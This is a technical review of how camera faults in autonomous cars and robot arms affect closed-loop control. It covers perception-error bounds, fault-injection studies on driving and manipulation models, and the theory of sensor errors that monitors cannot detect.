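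Dean and Recht give an example that shows why the perception error must never be large, even at a single point. Their system drifts away from its target unless the controller corrects it, like a balancing pole. The perception map is exact within a certain interval, except at one point, where it outputs zero. Outside the interval it always outputs zero. A planned path leads the system onto the bad point, where the controller receives a zero and fails to make the needed correction, so the system reaches the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge, the map outputs zero, as if the system were on target, while the system moves away exponentially. The map's average error within the interval is still zero, because a single point does not affect the average.

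Guaranteeing accuracy at every point takes far more data than achieving good average accuracy. Dean and Recht's method estimates a position by averaging the positions recorded for similar training images. The upper limit on the resulting loss in control performance shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p + 4)), where T is the number of training images and p is the number of quantities the image reveals. With two position coordinates, halving the limit takes about 64 times as many images. Dean and Recht consider this acceptable because many control problems involve only a few such quantities.

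### Staying where the perception map is accurate

A perception map is usually most accurate near the positions in its training data. If an error pushes the car away from them, the map becomes less accurate, and the larger errors may push the car further still. Dean and colleagues worked out the conditions under which these errors stop growing.

The first half concerns the map. Let D be the car's distance from the nearest training position, R the largest error at the training positions themselves, and S the steepest rate at which the error grows as the car moves away. Within a radius r of the training data,

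error ≤ R + S D

To estimate S, the researchers collect a second set of images densely around each training position, then take the steepest increase they find and add a safety margin for the gaps between samples. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the spacing requires 16 times as many samples.

The second half concerns the loop. Let P be the largest distance from the training data that the car would reach with perfect perception, because of its planned route and outside disturbances. Let G be the largest deviation that a perception error of at most one metre can cause, whatever its pattern in time. Then

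D ≤ P + G × (largest error)

In the worked loop, G is K(1 + (1 − K) + (1 − K)² + …), which equals 1 for every gain between 0 and 1. The constant bias is the error that reaches this worst case. Putting the two halves together gives

D ≤ (P + G R) / (1 − G S)

largest error ≤ (R + S P) / (1 − G S)

The theorem holds if GS is less than 1 and the limit on D is no larger than r. (The published formula for the error leaves out the S in front of P, but the steps of the proof produce it.) The error limit applies only near the training data, and the car stays there only if the error is limited. This isn't circular, because each position depends only on earlier errors. A car that starts in the safe region has a limited error at the first step, which keeps it in the region for the second, and so on.

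In an invented example, the error is at most 0.05 metres at the training positions and grows by S = 0.3 metres per metre of distance from them, and the planned deviation is 0.2 metres. With G = 1, the car stays within 0.25/0.7 = 0.36 metres of the training data and the error stays below 0.16 metres. The guarantee holds if the error limit is valid up to a radius of 0.5 metres. If S were 0.6, the limit on the distance would rise to 0.63 metres, which is outside that radius, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

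Worst-case arguments of this kind are often too pessimistic, so Dean and colleagues checked whether a weaker condition would do. For one class of systems it would not: they constructed errors that make the loop unstable as soon as GS reaches 1. The worked loop allows a simple version. Suppose the map always under-reports the offset, so that e = −Sx. The loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − K(1 − S)) xₖ

If the map's reading is only a quarter of the true offset, S is 0.75 and the offset still shrinks by 5 per cent per step, so the car returns to the centre, but more slowly. An error of 0.3 metres at an offset of 0.4 metres therefore does no lasting damage if it disappears along with the offset. At S = 1 the reading is always zero and the car never returns, and above 1 the controller steers the wrong way.

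The researchers tested the method with images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated vehicle had to follow a closed path using only a dashboard camera. They tried two perception maps. One was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and the other matched each image against about 200 reference images with known positions. For both maps, the error grew with distance from the training data, roughly as the theory assumes. Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the theorem's condition stayed close to the training data. Standard designs that ignored the condition drifted away from the training data until perception and control both failed. The vehicle's motion followed much simpler equations than a real car's, and it could accelerate independently in two directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the spiral exists and that a controller can prevent it, but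 weaker evidence of how large the safe region would be for a real car.

### When the fault changes the image

The theorem assumes that the image is a fixed function q of the state, and a camera fault breaks this assumption. R and S describe the map p applied to images from q. Mud on the lens changes q, and nobody has measured R and S for the new function.

A limit learned on clean images may still be usable if the fault changes the map's output by at most δ. R then becomes R + δ, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. With the numbers above, the guarantee holds for δ up to 0.1 metres. A camera turned sideways by half a degree misplaces a point 20 metres ahead by 0.17 metres, so this rotation would be too large if the map estimated the lane's position at that distance.

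Dean and colleagues mention in a footnote that their results extend to random image changes if the map's response to them is limited, which they think is likely for pixel noise, changes in brightness and small occlusions. Somebody still has to establish that limit for each fault and each network. Ceccarelli and Secci's tests with colour fringes showed that a fault's appearance is a poor guide to how strongly a network will respond.

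A frozen image has no δ. After the freeze, the error is 0.1 − x, which grows by one metre for every metre the car moves, so S = 1. The worked loop loses its guarantee at this value. A late image does not fit the assumption because it depends on the car's earlier position rather than its current one.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) include the missing variable by writing the perception output as h(x, e), where x is the true state and e is the environment, such as rain, fog or lighting, rather than the perception error. Before operation, they learn from data which true states could produce each output under the conditions experts have listed. During operation, the system looks up those states and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. For example, if a car 22 metres ahead could also produce a reading of 30 metres in fog, the controller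 brakes as if the car were 22 metres away.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected system had violated its safety limits. It kept 33 of them (73 per cent) safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to learned sets that did not contain the true state. The result supports the method for conditions that someone anticipated. The method can treat a cracked lens as an environment, just as it treats fog, but the correction helps only if the training data include cracked lenses.

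### Nonlinear and end-to-end controllers

Dean and colleagues' proof covers linear systems, in which doubling a push doubles the response. Most robots are not linear. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems and lets the error limit vary with the state, so the controller can plan around places where the camera works badly. In one simulation, a car had to cross a car park using images from an overhead camera, with an almost opaque patch over the middle of the view. The method steered the car around the patch and reached the goal in 98.5 per cent of runs, compared with 93.5 per cent for a certainty-equivalent controller, which drove through the patch.

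The patch was there when the researchers measured the error limit, so the limit accounts for it. It does not account for mud that lands on the lens during the journey. Leeman and colleagues state that their limit is most reliable near the data used to calibrate it and that a new environment calls for a new calibration. Calibration needs little data, since 50 samples gave a limit that held for 91 per cent of test positions and 500 gave 99 per cent. But it also needs the true positions, which a car with a newly dirty lens does not have. They leave total occlusion to future work. The method also ran on real hardware, a small wheeled robot in an office. All three runs stayed within the predicted limits, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

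*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses proof instead of sampling. It breaks a scene into objects, calculates how much each pixel can change when the objects move, and carries these limits through the network to find a region that the machine cannot leave. The demonstrations are simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The proof covers only image changes caused by the objects' movements, so it does not cover errors such as a water drop on the lens.

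End-to-end controllers pose a harder problem because they have no intermediate y whose error a theorem could limit. Engineers often train them by imitation, on recordings of an expert's actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can then compound exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable and the controller knows its exact state. Recordings of a good expert contain few deviations, so two machines can look the same in the recordings and yet need opposite corrections once they are off the path. A learner that copies the expert smoothly will make at least one of them unstable. In a simulated system built to show the effect, sending no commands eventually worked better than every trained controller, because the system's own stability removed the initial error.

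The result describes the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid it. Compounding stays limited if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's path. For stable machines, outputting several actions at a time, a method called action chunking, also helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that many robot arms meet the stability condition by design. The learned model outputs target positions for the gripper, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. Neither paper deals with camera faults, but a fault can push a machine off the recorded paths just as a learning error can, and then the same mathematics applies.

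With chunking, an error in one camera frame can affect every action in the chunk. In the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, which involved no images, the controller carried out up to eight actions before it used a new reading of the system's state. A camera-based controller that did the same at 20 steps a second would base up to 0.4 seconds of movement on a single frame.

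## What happens when the cameras of cars and robots are made to fail?

The guarantees in the previous section do not cover a cracked lens or a network that turns images straight into steering commands, so researchers often measure the harm directly. In fault injection, they introduce a fault, usually by altering every image before it reaches the controller, and record what the machine does. In a closed-loop test, the machine acts on the altered images, so errors can accumulate as they would in real use.

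### Early driving experiments

*AVFI*, by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, describes an early tool of this kind for the CARLA simulator. The simulated car had one forward-facing camera and a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation. When the researchers added noise, solid or transparent patches, or water drops to the images, the car completed fewer journeys and committed more traffic violations per kilometre, and the results varied more between scenarios. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds, also significantly increased the number of violations. In the worked lane-keeping loop, a late command has the same effect as a late image. The researchers called their results preliminary, and they tested only one network.

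Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program from Comma.ai that can steer and brake certain production cars. The version they used relied on radar to keep its distance and on a camera to find the lane markings. They ran 5,640 simulated drives behind another vehicle, each with a fault in the radar, the camera, or the car's own speed and steering sensors. They timed the faults to begin in dangerous situations, for example when the car was too close to the vehicle ahead and getting closer.

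The situation chosen to trigger the faults arose in 3,678 drives, and 1,316 of these ended in a hazard, meaning that the car left its lane, came too close to the vehicle ahead or stopped for no reason. Openpilot gave no alert in 402 of these hazards, or 30.5 per cent. When the faults began at random times instead, it gave no alert in 54 per cent of hazards.

Only four kinds of alert appeared in the experiment: lost radar data, lost camera data, excessive steering demand and imminent collision. None of them depended on image quality, so an image full of raindrops could trigger an alert only through its effect on the car. The alerts came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard on average, depending on the scenario, while drivers take about 1.8 seconds to react to a visual warning. If the camera data stopped altogether, openpilot alerted the driver and gave up control without slowing the car.

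The figures for individual camera faults are a poor guide to openpilot itself. Its lane-detection network was not public, so Rubaiyat and colleagues wrote a small substitute and gave it recorded road images, which they shifted sideways to match the car's movement. Rain caused a hazard in 93 per cent of the drives in which it took effect and patches of mud or snow on the lens in 51 per cent, while fog and blur caused none. Their test that bypassed the substitute's image processing is more informative about openpilot. When they added errors directly to the detected lane positions, 539 of 540 drives ended in a hazard, so the control software had almost no protection against a wrong lane position.

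Ceccarelli and Secci followed their tests on still images with 2,700 simulated drives in CARLA, totaling about 80 hours. The car had to reach a destination along a straight road, around one corner or across town, using one camera and a speed reading. It made 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 fault settings, and every drive ended at the first collision. With clean images it collided four times, always on the routes across town. A single dead pixel (five collisions) and faint banding (six) made almost no difference. Black images, blur, heavy noise, condensation and a broken lens caused the most collisions, even though the network had been trained on blurred and noisy images.

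Even with black images, the car completed some of the straight routes, because it drove ahead and nothing was in the way. With less severe faults, most collisions happened in turns, and the car could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front of it. In a few drives it stopped for another vehicle and never started again, so the car could have a low success rate even with a fault that caused few collisions.

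The result for the broken lens is surprising, because object detectors had mostly worked well on still images with scratches. FastBox scored 83 on average with a damaged lens and 87 on clean images. The comparison is loose, because the driving test used only one picture of a broken lens, a different network and much smaller images. But tests on still images may not predict how a machine will drive.

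### Steering errors and path errors

Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, compared the two kinds of test on the same machine. Their one-tenth-scale model car drove between lane marks in a laboratory, and a network turned each camera image into a steering value. They injected five faults (blur, rain, cracks, speckle noise and coloured fringes) at three intensities.

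For the open-loop test, the researchers recorded a drive without faults. They then added each fault to the recorded images and, with the car standing still, measured how far the network's steering values moved from the original ones. For the closed-loop test, they let the car drive with the fault and measured how far its path departed from the normal one. They scaled both measures so that the worst case scored 1.

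| Fault (slight / medium / extreme) | Steering error, recorded images | Path error, car driving |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.22 / 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.32 / 0.54 / 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Cracks | 0.30 / 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Speckle noise | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.35 / 1.00 / 0.62 |
| Coloured fringes | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.17 / 0.52 / 0.46 |

Slight coloured fringes produced almost the largest steering error of the 15 cases but the smallest path error. Across all 15 cases, the rank correlation between steering error and path error is only about 0.25, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

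Feedback could explain part of this, because it suppresses errors that change quickly, and the steering measure ignores how quickly errors change. But the path measurements are weak evidence. The car could not measure its position directly, so Khound and colleagues calculated its path from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Because errors in such a calculation grow quickly, they used only about six seconds of driving, and each path value comes from a single test. They present the numbers as an illustration of their method, and they gave the open-loop measure three quarters of the weight in their combined score because they trusted it more.

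### Cameras backed up by lidar

A car with lidar has a second measurement of where obstacles are. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They simulated 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, each in 100 traffic scenarios. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the run without the fault had none. Violations included collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive.

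A search program adjusted the details of each fault, such as the length and angle of the rain streaks, to find settings that caused trouble. The counts are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical dirty lens. These are the averages over ten repetitions of the experiment:

| Camera fault | Violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34 |
| Colour noise | 33 |
| Overexposure | 28 |
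| Partly covered lens | 26 |
| Blur | 25 |
| Mud spots | 25 |
| Snow on the lens | 23 |
| Raindrops | 10 |
| Wrong white balance | 9 |
| Ice | 3 |
| Dust | 2 |
| Camera turned or shifted in its mount | 0.6 each |
| Mist | 0.2 |

Lidar faults did far more damage, with averages from 51 for internal circuit noise to 95 for a lidar that had turned in its mount. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Apollo taking the positions of obstacles mainly from lidar and using the camera to help classify them. Camera misalignment can misplace obstacles by many metres in a camera-only car, but it therefore did almost no harm in Apollo.

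Lidar can't replace information that only the camera provides, such as colour. When the wrong white balance gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo misclassified green traffic lights as red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish tint, it misclassified yellow lights as green and drove on. Lidar also helps less when one cause affects both sensors. Strong light overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar's detectors, and the two faults together significantly increased the number of violations.

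The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on the lens, turned or shifted the lidar, and shone a strong light at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of cars and pedestrians. For each fault they picked ten violations from the simulation, and repeated this selection five times. On average, 60 per cent of the violations recurred with paper on the lens, 62 per cent with confetti, about 80 per cent with the lidar faults and 92 per cent with strong light.

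About four in ten of the simulated camera violations thus did not recur on the road. The test used only cases that had gone wrong in simulation, so it gives no estimate of how many real violations the simulator would miss.

### Disturbances that come and go

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that working lidar did not protect two end-to-end driving systems, TransFuser and InterFuser, from camera disturbances in CARLA tests. Both systems use cameras together with other sensors, including lidar. The tests disturbed only the camera images, with blur, coloured strips or small pixel changes that create false objects. The paper studied deliberate attacks, but blur also has many accidental causes.

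They measured the damage with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and hitting a pedestrian by 0.5. The table gives the results for blur, at 20 frames a second:

| Blurred frames | TransFuser: score | TransFuser: mean distance from lane centre | InterFuser: score | InterFuser: mean distance from lane centre |
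|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74 | 0.14 m |
| Every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |
| Every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26 | 0.10 m |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |

Blurring about two images a second was enough to reduce TransFuser's score from 100 to 36, which is what a completed route scores with two vehicle collisions. Yet the car stayed as close to the lane centre as before. This fits the worked example of a control loop, in which feedback averages out brief errors in the measured position. But one wrong decision at a critical moment can cause a collision or a missed red light, which later clean images cannot undo.

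Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to a separate safety controller that restricts its commands. The controller also made InterFuser stop unnecessarily even with clean images, and it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. A car can also score low without crashing. With strong coloured strips in every frame, TransFuser covered only about three metres of the 1,130-metre route and committed no infractions.

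All the drives used a single route, and some of the results are erratic. Medium-strength strips in every fourth frame left TransFuser with a perfect score, while the same strips in every eleventh frame reduced its score to 22. The collapse under constant blur is hard to attribute to chance because it occurred in both systems, but the scores for intermittent disturbances could be quite different on other routes or in repeated drives.

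### Robot arms with black or frozen cameras

Robot arms often use two cameras, a fixed one that shows the whole scene and one on the wrist that shows the gripper and the object up close. Suh and colleagues made one camera go black or freeze while the other kept working. They tested two models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, on a simulated arm that had to pick up objects and put them in the right place. They trained one version of each model with proprioception, which is a robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper, and one version without it.

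The fault began either at the start of the task or shortly after the gripper had closed, and it lasted until the end. For faults from the start, each success rate below comes from 450 attempts:

| Fault | π0.5 | π0.5 without proprioception | GR00T | GR00T without proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Scene camera black | 29% | 9% | 52% | 34% |
| Scene camera frozen | 6% | 0.2% | 9% | 5% |
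| Wrist camera black | 13% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When given proprioception, both models did worse with a frozen image than with a black one from the same camera. Wrist camera failures did less harm if they began after the gripper had closed. In a further set of 150 attempts per condition, π0.5 succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts when its wrist camera was black from the start, but in 77 per cent when the camera went black after the gripper had closed. For a frozen wrist camera, the figures were 0 and 69 per cent. The robot probably uses the wrist camera mainly to grasp the object. It still needs the scene camera afterwards to find the destination, and only 7 per cent of attempts succeeded when that camera froze after the gripper had closed.

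Both wrist-camera faults ruin most attempts if they begin at the start, but they differ greatly in what else the robot does. These figures are for π0.5 with proprioception:

| Outcome | No fault | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Attempts that moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Time in contact with something other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
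| Attempts with a force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Attempts in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The force measurement includes the arm pressing against itself, so not every case involves the arm hitting its surroundings. The movement commands were almost the same size under both faults (0.67 and 0.65 in the model's own units, compared with 0.76 normally), so their size can't explain the difference. Their direction is a more likely explanation.

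As the opening section described, commands under a frozen wrist camera match normal ones almost exactly for the first 20 steps and then diverge. As in the frozen-frame calculation for the car, this is probably because the arm approaches the object while the wrist image still shows the original distance, so the model keeps commanding an approach the arm has already made. By steps 50 to 79, the commands are almost unrelated to normal ones. With a black wrist image, the median cosine similarity to normal commands at that stage was still 0.74 for π0.5 and 0.76 for GR00T, as long as the models had proprioception.

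The violent movements also took time to develop. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 exceeded a joint's speed limit in 6.7 per cent of attempts, but never within 50 steps (2.5 seconds) of the fault.

Black images also made the models switch more often between opening and closing the gripper, which cosine similarity misses because it covers only the direction in which the gripper travels. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the object in 29 per cent of attempts and GR00T in 43 per cent. When the camera froze instead, both dropped it in 7 per cent. A plausible reason for the difference is that the frozen image shows the fingers closed around the object, which remains true while the robot carries it. With proprioception, the drop rates were 4 and 7 per cent under blackout and 2 and 4 per cent under freezing,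 too close to establish a difference.

Suh and colleagues used the simulator to hide individual things from one camera and find out what proprioception can replace. When they hid the gripper's fingers from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts with proprioception and 25 per cent without it. For GR00T, the figures were 88 and 13 per cent. When they hid the objects instead, no version succeeded in more than 3 per cent of attempts, although the scene camera still showed the objects. Joint measurements can make up for lost information about the robot, but they contain no information about the objects.

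Proprioception did not reduce every kind of damage. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, π0.5 moved other objects in 43 per cent of attempts with proprioception and 37 per cent without it. Each version was trained only once, so a gap of this size may be due to chance.

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a WidowX, a real robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start. With proprioception, the robot succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked, in nine when the scene camera's image was black and in five when it was frozen. In two of the nine successful trials with a black image, the robot touched something other than the block on the way. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera had either fault. Without proprioception, it also failed every trial with a fault in the scene camera.

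### Late and contradictory views

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covers more models and more kinds of camera error, in about 196,000 simulated attempts. It tests three vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. With normal images, all six succeeded in more than 92 per cent of attempts. When one camera's images were delayed, frozen or replayed while the other's stayed current, the models' average success rate fell to between 17 and 35 per cent.

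Five of the six models depended more on the wrist camera than on the scene camera. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts without the wrist view and 43 per cent without the scene view. The exception was LaWAM, one of the world-action models, which succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts without the wrist view and 1 per cent without the scene view. All six models learned from the same standard demonstrations, so the task alone does not determine which camera a model depends on more.

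In another set of tests, one camera view contradicted the other. π0.5 succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts when the views disagreed about the number of objects, 57 per cent when they disagreed about whether an object was there, and 53 per cent when they disagreed about its position. Success in the first case does not prove that the model resolved the contradiction, because an extra object in one view may not change where the robot has to reach.

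Suh and colleagues moved the target by three centimetres in one camera's image only and calculated π0.5's next movement without carrying it out. When the gripper was within six centimetres of the target, this change shifted the movement by 87 per cent of the full correction if made in the wrist image, but by only 3 per cent if made in the scene image. At that distance, a working scene camera would therefore do little to correct an error in the wrist image.

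A high success rate can also mean that a model hardly needs its camera images. In *LIBERO-VPro*, models still succeeded 81 to 93 per cent of the time when the target object was hidden for part or all of the task. But when the target was moved and a different object put in its usual place, π0.5 succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, and no other model did better. The models had evidently memorised where things usually are. Like the car that finished a straight road with black images, they can pass a test under a camera fault because the actions they would have taken anyway happen to suit the scene.

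### Simulation compared with hardware

In these experiments, the harm depends more on what the machine needs from the camera at that moment than on how much of the image is damaged. A car needs more visual information in a turn than on a straight road, and a robot arm needs its wrist camera more before the grasp than after it. A second source of information helps only if it provides what the faulty camera has lost. Lidar, for example, can measure distance but can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

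Simulation and hardware agree that the wrist camera is critical for π0.5, but they disagree about the scene camera. *LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 attempts on a real Franka arm, with ten trials for each combination of model, task and condition. The table compares its results for π0.5 with those from the WidowX:

| Scene-camera fault | Success in the same study's simulation | Success on the real arm |
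|---|---|---|
| Black, WidowX | 29% | 9 of 10 |
| Frozen, WidowX | 6% | 5 of 10 |
| Black, Franka | 43% (several kinds of missing view) | 0 of 10 and 1 of 10, in two tasks |
| Late, Franka | 21% (including frozen and replayed images) | 2 of 10 and 10 of 10, in two tasks |

Simulation underestimated success with a black scene camera in one study and overestimated it in the other. With only ten trials, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 60 and 98 per cent, but chance cannot explain the gap between nine successes and none or one. The training may matter a great deal, since leaving out proprioception on the WidowX reduced nine successes to none.

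The effect also varied by task. In the Franka test, delaying the scene image by only one planning cycle spoiled most attempts to pick up an object and place it, but not a simpler task in which the robot moved a box from left to right. With the same delay, LaWAM's successes in the simpler task fell from eight to four.

The WidowX also did not consistently reproduce the pattern of dangerous joint movements seen in simulation, where frozen images drove the arm's joints close to their limits far more often than black images did. The WidowX's controller cuts off any command that would move a joint too far in one step or beyond a set position. This safeguard can restrain the arm without detecting that the camera has failed.

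## Which camera errors can no monitor detect?

Some camera errors would escape any monitor because they produce the same readings as a healthy system. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines an error as undetectable if the machine could have produced the same readings in normal operation, perhaps from a different starting point. A monitor's verdict depends only on the record of readings and commands, so two identical records always get the same verdict. Most of this theory comes from research on deliberate tampering, but the paper's equations also describe ordinary sensor failures. Other camera faults go unreported because the monitor is poor. Openpilot, for example, had no alert that depended on image quality.

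### A constant bias and the rank test

In the lane-keeping loop, the car's position follows xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ. Suppose the camera has turned in its mount and reads yₖ = xₖ + b, where the bias b is constant. To find out whether anyone could work out b, treat it as a second state variable that never changes. The first two readings then give two equations, with the known command moved to the left:

y₀ = x₀ + b

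y₁ − u₀ = x₀ + b

The coefficients on the right form the rows of the observability matrix, (1, 1) and (1, 1). The matrix's rank, which is its number of independent rows, is one, too low to determine two unknowns. Every later reading adds the same row, so the rank stays at one. If y₀ is 0.3, the car may be 0.3 metres right of the centre with an accurate camera, or in the centre with a camera that reads 0.3 too high. This is why the loop could settle at a biased position without any sign of it in the readings.

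Now take a camera that watches a self-closing door. Let x be the angle by which the door is open, and suppose it shrinks by 10 per cent per step, so that xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + uₖ. The equations become

y₀ = x₀ + b

y₁ − u₀ = 0.9x₀ + b

The rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 1) are independent, so the rank is two. Subtracting the equations gives x₀ = 10(y₀ − y₁ + u₀). If nobody pushes the door and the readings are 23 and 21 degrees, the door was open by 20 degrees and the camera reads 3 degrees too high. The door has a natural resting point, and the camera's reading there reveals the bias. A car moves in the same way wherever it is in the lane, so its motion doesn't show where the centre is.

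The same algebra shows what any undetectable error must look like. Let the machine follow xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ, and let the camera add an error eₖ that may change over time. The readings look normal only if they follow the same equation, yₖ₊₁ = ayₖ + uₖ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

eₖ₊₁ = aeₖ

An undetectable error therefore grows or shrinks exactly as the machine's state would without commands. Such errors shrink towards zero for the door, stay constant for the car, and grow exponentially for a balancing pole whose tilt grows by 10 per cent per step.

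The rank test is pass-or-fail, and a pass can be of little practical use because small mistakes in the readings may cause large errors in the result. A one-degree mistake in one of the door readings changes the calculated angle by ten degrees. Comparing readings ten steps apart reduces this to about 1.5 degrees. If the door closed by only 1 per cent per step, using two successive readings would magnify a mistake a hundredfold, although the rank would still be two.

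Tiny errors in the model of the machine can also change the result of the rank test, which gives the number of corrupted measurements a system can tolerate. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studied monitors for learned controllers in mobile phone networks and found that this number changed by a factor of three when the model was wrong by a fraction of a per cent.

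### Wind, test movements and frozen images

The calculation assumes that no unknown force acts on the door. A steady draught that pushes the door by 0.3 degrees per step would hold it open at three degrees. If the door starts at 23 degrees in this draught, a perfect camera reads 23, then 21, and eventually 3. A camera that reads three degrees too high gives the same readings for a door that starts at 20 degrees in still air. Adding the strength of the draught as a third unknown leaves the rank at two, so no monitor can distinguish the draught from the camera's bias.

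Wind can hide a frozen image in the same way. When the image in the lane-keeping loop froze at 0.1 metres, the controller kept steering the car two centimetres to the left per step, but the reading did not change. In still air, the unchanged reading is evidence of a fault from the first step. But if a crosswind pushed a car with a working camera two centimetres to the right per step, the same steering would hold it at exactly 0.1 metres. Its readings and commands would match those of the car with the frozen camera, which leaves its lane.

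A monitor can tell a live reading from a frozen one by adding a small steering movement and checking whether the reading follows it. However, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a test movement cannot reveal an error that meets their condition for being undetectable, because the movement changes the readings by the same amount with and without the error. If a car moves ten centimetres to the right, the reading rises by ten centimetres whether or not the camera is biased. Pasqualetti and colleagues also point out that replayed sensor data, the deliberate counterpart of a frozen image, is not the worst case, because test signals can expose it.

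These limits apply only to a particular set of signals. The frozen camera and the car in the wind give identical position readings but different images. A monitor that compares successive frames can tell the two cases apart, because live images differ from one frame to the next, at least in their noise.

### How many sensors does it take?

A second sensor may reveal a bias that the machine's motion does not. Suppose a car also has a satellite receiver and a detailed map, which together measure its position in the lane. The camera reads 0.3 metres and the receiver reads 0. The difference does not depend on where the car is, so it proves that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. The rank test gives the same result, because there are now three unknowns (the position and two biases) and the rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a rank of only two.

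If a third position sensor also reads 0 and at most one sensor is wrong, the camera is the faulty one. A wheel-speed sensor would not help, because it can only check changes in the camera's position readings, and a constant bias leaves those changes correct.

Noise makes it harder to identify a faulty sensor by majority vote. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three sensors that measure the same slowly wandering quantity. Without noise, the two good sensors would agree exactly and the majority would be right, but noise makes all three always differ a little. The paper's method combines each pair of sensors into an estimate and checks whether both sensors remain consistent with it over a long period. An estimate that passes this test is, on average, about as accurate as one made knowing which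 sensor was faulty.

Noise can still mask small errors, but the damage they do is limited. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) gives formulas for the limits. For example, a system might have three identical position sensors, each with up to five centimetres of noise, and an alarm that sounds when any sensor differs from the average of the three by more than about nine centimetres. If only one sensor is faulty and no alarm sounds, the formulas limit that sensor's error to 27 centimetres and the error of the average to 14.

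*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) defines a system as s-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any s sensors. The paper proves the general rule that, without noise, an exact state estimate can be guaranteed with up to k faulty sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

The number 2k comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Suppose two different states could each explain the readings if up to k sensors were faulty, with possibly different faulty sensors in each case. At most 2k sensors are faulty under at least one explanation. The rest are correct under both, so they would give the same readings for two different states. This cannot happen if those remaining sensors make the system observable. If they do not, two such states exist, and no calculation can determine which is the true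 one.

Detecting faults takes fewer sensors than correcting them. To detect k faults, the system only has to stay observable after any k sensors are removed. Lee and colleagues prove that the same set of sensors can therefore detect twice as many faults as it can correct. For sensors that each measure the car's position, detecting k faults takes k + 1 sensors and correcting them takes 2k + 1.

A system that can detect faults but not correct them can still narrow down the possible states. According to *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), if a system is k-sparse observable, only a finite number of states could explain the readings, while without this property the number may be infinite. In the example with two sensors, the possible states are 0.3 and 0 metres.

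In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) build a controller from such a list. Their safety filter changes the planned command as little as possible to make it safe for every state on the list. The filter does not need to identify the faulty sensor, but it works only if some command is safe for all of those states. There may be none if one state requires steering left and another requires steering right. The researchers tested the filter on a simulated wheeled vehicle.

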